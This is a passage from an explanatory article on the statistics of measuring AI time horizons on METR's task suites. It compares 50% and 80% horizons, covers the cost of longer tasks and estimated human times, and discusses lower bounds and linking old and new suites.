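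The same difficulty affected forecasts. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a central range of 15 to 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, she raised the prediction to over 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's existing suite. The November figure is much closer to her first forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it cannot show which forecast was better.

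Some of the open-ended tasks had the opposite problem. AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A task that every system fails gives only an upper bound on the threshold, just as a task that every system passes gives only a lower bound. AI systems also did worse than people on another task, which was to score philosophical arguments.

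Kinniment and colleagues also include a capability index, the MCI. An index of this kind can rank systems without expressing their ability in hours. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score but is harder to interpret than a time horizon.

### When the 80% horizon is the better measurement

Measuring a 50% horizon normally takes fewer runs than measuring an 80% horizon, but that assumes the tester has tasks of the right length. With a fixed suite, the precision of a horizon depends on how far it is from the lengths where the suite provides most of its information:

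variance of the horizon ≈ (1 / slope²) × (1 / W + d² / V)

In the formula, each task has a weight of p × (1 − p), where p is the system's chance of passing it. W is the sum of the weights, and d is the distance in doublings between the horizon and the weighted average task length. V is the weighted sum of the tasks' squared distances from that average.

In the example, W is 11.6, V is 17.8, and the average length is 6.8 hours. The 80% horizon is 0.24 doublings from the average, with a standard error of 0.50 doublings. The 50% horizon is 2.55 doublings away, with a standard error of 1.12. With tasks of these lengths, measuring the 50% horizon as precisely as the 80% horizon would take about five times as many tasks.

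The usual preference for the 50% horizon over the 80% horizon therefore reverses when the average task length is closer to the 80% horizon. This happens when the system passes more than two thirds of tasks of that length, because two thirds is halfway between 50% and 80% in log-odds.

If tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the estimate of the 80% horizon becomes more precise than that of the 50% horizon once the system passes more than about 23% of the longest tasks. At a slope of 0.6, this happens when the longest tasks are about four times as long as the 50% horizon. For a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours, that is a 50% horizon of about 7 hours, or less if long tasks are scarce, as they are in METR's suite.

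METR's results without the public tasks fit this pattern. Without the corrections for length errors, METR's figures give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes with all tasks and 51 minutes without the public ones, a fall of 27%. Its 50% horizon fell by 40%. For most other systems, which were further from the ceiling, the 80% horizon changed more than the 50% horizon.

An 80% horizon is even more sensitive to the curve's shape. METR describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and says it would be better to use a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. When a system passes almost every task, a tester who reports the 80% horizon should therefore check it against the actual success rate on tasks of about that length.

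Nguyen and Fithian suggest another way to stay inside the range. They plot each system's predicted success rate at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. When the rate at one length approaches 100%, the rates at longer lengths can still show progress.

Moving from a 50% to an 80% success level only delays the problem. At a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that is a delay of about eight months. The new 80% horizon is also comparable only with earlier 80% horizons, because adding it to a chart of 50% horizons would make capability appear to fall.

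### The cost of longer tasks

Adding longer tasks is the only remedy that measures the missing part of the curve, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human completion times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Writing the tasks would cost extra. At the same hourly rate, getting two completion times for each of the ten 64-hour tasks in the example would cost about $400,000.

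If horizons double every 3.6 months, the tasks needed to measure them get about ten times longer each year. The cost of timing each task rises just as fast, and a task that takes a person months may be out of date before anyone finishes timing it.

A tester cannot save money by joining short tasks together to make a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them at once. Cotra doubts that much software work is long by this standard. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can usually be divided, and a project of several years nearly always can.

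If that is right, an AI system that can do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size by dividing them up. Beyond a certain length, longer tasks would be hardly any harder, and the 50% horizon could jump from weeks to years after a small gain in ability. Cotra expects that dividing projects will not work fully, because team members benefit from understanding the whole project. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

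### Estimated human times

Testers can avoid most of the cost by estimating how long people would take, as METR did for most of its longest tasks. Random errors in these estimates are manageable. Judging by METR's figures for random error, two independent estimates are about as accurate as one successful human attempt.

Errors that affect all the estimates in the same direction are more serious, because adding more tasks does not reduce them. Suppose the ten 64-hour tasks in the example really take people 32 hours. The system passes more of them than it would if they really took 64 hours, and the fitted 50% horizon rises from 40 to about 61 hours. The 80% horizon rises only from 8 to 9 hours, because it depends mainly on the shorter tasks.

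*WeirdML time horizons* uses language models to estimate how long the tasks in a machine-learning benchmark would take humans. Its author checked these figures against personal estimates for only three tasks and found them much too high. The author trusts the growth rate, a doubling of the horizon about every five months, more than the horizons themselves, which is reasonable if the error is the same at all task lengths.

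A compromise is to estimate how long every long task takes humans, then time people on a random sample of those tasks to correct the average error. With METR's figures for random error and one successful timing per task, a sample of five tasks would determine the average error only to within a factor of three in either direction, and a sample of twenty to within a factor of 1.8. METR has human times for just five of its 31 long tasks, so its estimates for the others could all be off by a factor of two without being detected.

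### Borrowing the slope

Using one slope for all AI systems narrows the interval without further testing. In the example, knowing the slope reduces the upper end of the 50% interval from 20,000 hours to 78. It also gives the interval the same relative width at every success level, so the reason for preferring 80% near the ceiling disappears if the slope is right.

If the assumed slope is wrong, the narrow interval is misleading. In the example, the 50% estimate is 57 hours with a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.6, and 31 hours with a slope of 0.7. The 80% estimate changes much less, from 8.4 to 7.9 hours. A tester who borrows the slope should therefore still give more weight to the 80% horizon when it is the only one inside the tested range.

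A shared slope did well in cross-validation, which is good evidence for using it within the suite. This is weaker evidence about longer tasks, because the held-out task families had the same range of lengths as the rest.

### Reporting a lower bound

A tester can also report only that the horizon exceeds a certain length. If a system passes five out of five independent tasks of 16 hours, its 50% horizon is very probably longer than 16 hours, because a system with a success rate of 50% or less would pass all five at most about 3% of the time. Ten passes out of 13 would also be enough at the usual 5% level. Showing that the 80% horizon exceeds 16 hours takes 14 passes out of 14.

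These bounds assume only that success falls with task length, that the tasks are a fair sample, and that the human times are accurate. They do not require a slope or a particular curve.

A lower bound can show that a system has reached a worrying level of capability, but a developer who wants to argue that a system is too weak to do serious harm needs an upper bound. Test results don't provide one when the system passes nearly every task. Lower bounds also hide progress, because two systems with horizons of 40 and 400 hours would both be reported as "more than 16 hours".

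### Linking one suite to the next

When a suite becomes too easy, testers can put its successor on the same scale through shared tasks or through AI systems that take both suites. In Time Horizon 1.1, 102 of the 228 tasks come unchanged from the original suite, and METR measured some of the same systems on both suites.

A single conversion factor cannot relate time horizons on the old suite to those on the new one. On the new suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of five systems from 2025 rose by 7% to 55%. Each doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.3 doublings on the new one. The growth rate rose by a similar factor, as the doubling time for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it added tasks without strict selection rules.

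A chart that joins results from the two suites without a correction can therefore show a change in growth that comes from the difference in tasks. Combining old results for systems before 2023 with new results for the rest, however, left METR's long-run doubling time unchanged at 196 days.

Shared tasks help least with the strongest systems. A system that passes nearly all of them could have almost any horizon above their range, so its estimate depends on the new, harder tasks. Testers need results from weaker systems to place those tasks on the old scale, but weaker systems may fail nearly all of them. The best tasks for connecting the two are ones that several systems of intermediate ability pass some of the time, and testers have to collect those results before the older systems are withdrawn. METR could re-estimate only 14 of 33 systems on its new suite, partly because some were no longer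 available.

Capability indices link many benchmarks in the same way. Forecasters have used them to estimate horizons beyond METR's range by fitting a relationship between index scores and measured horizons, then extending it to stronger systems. The horizons that Naam compared with companies' internal data were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index in this way. Even if the index score is precise, converting it into hours depends on a relationship that nobody has measured for those stronger systems.
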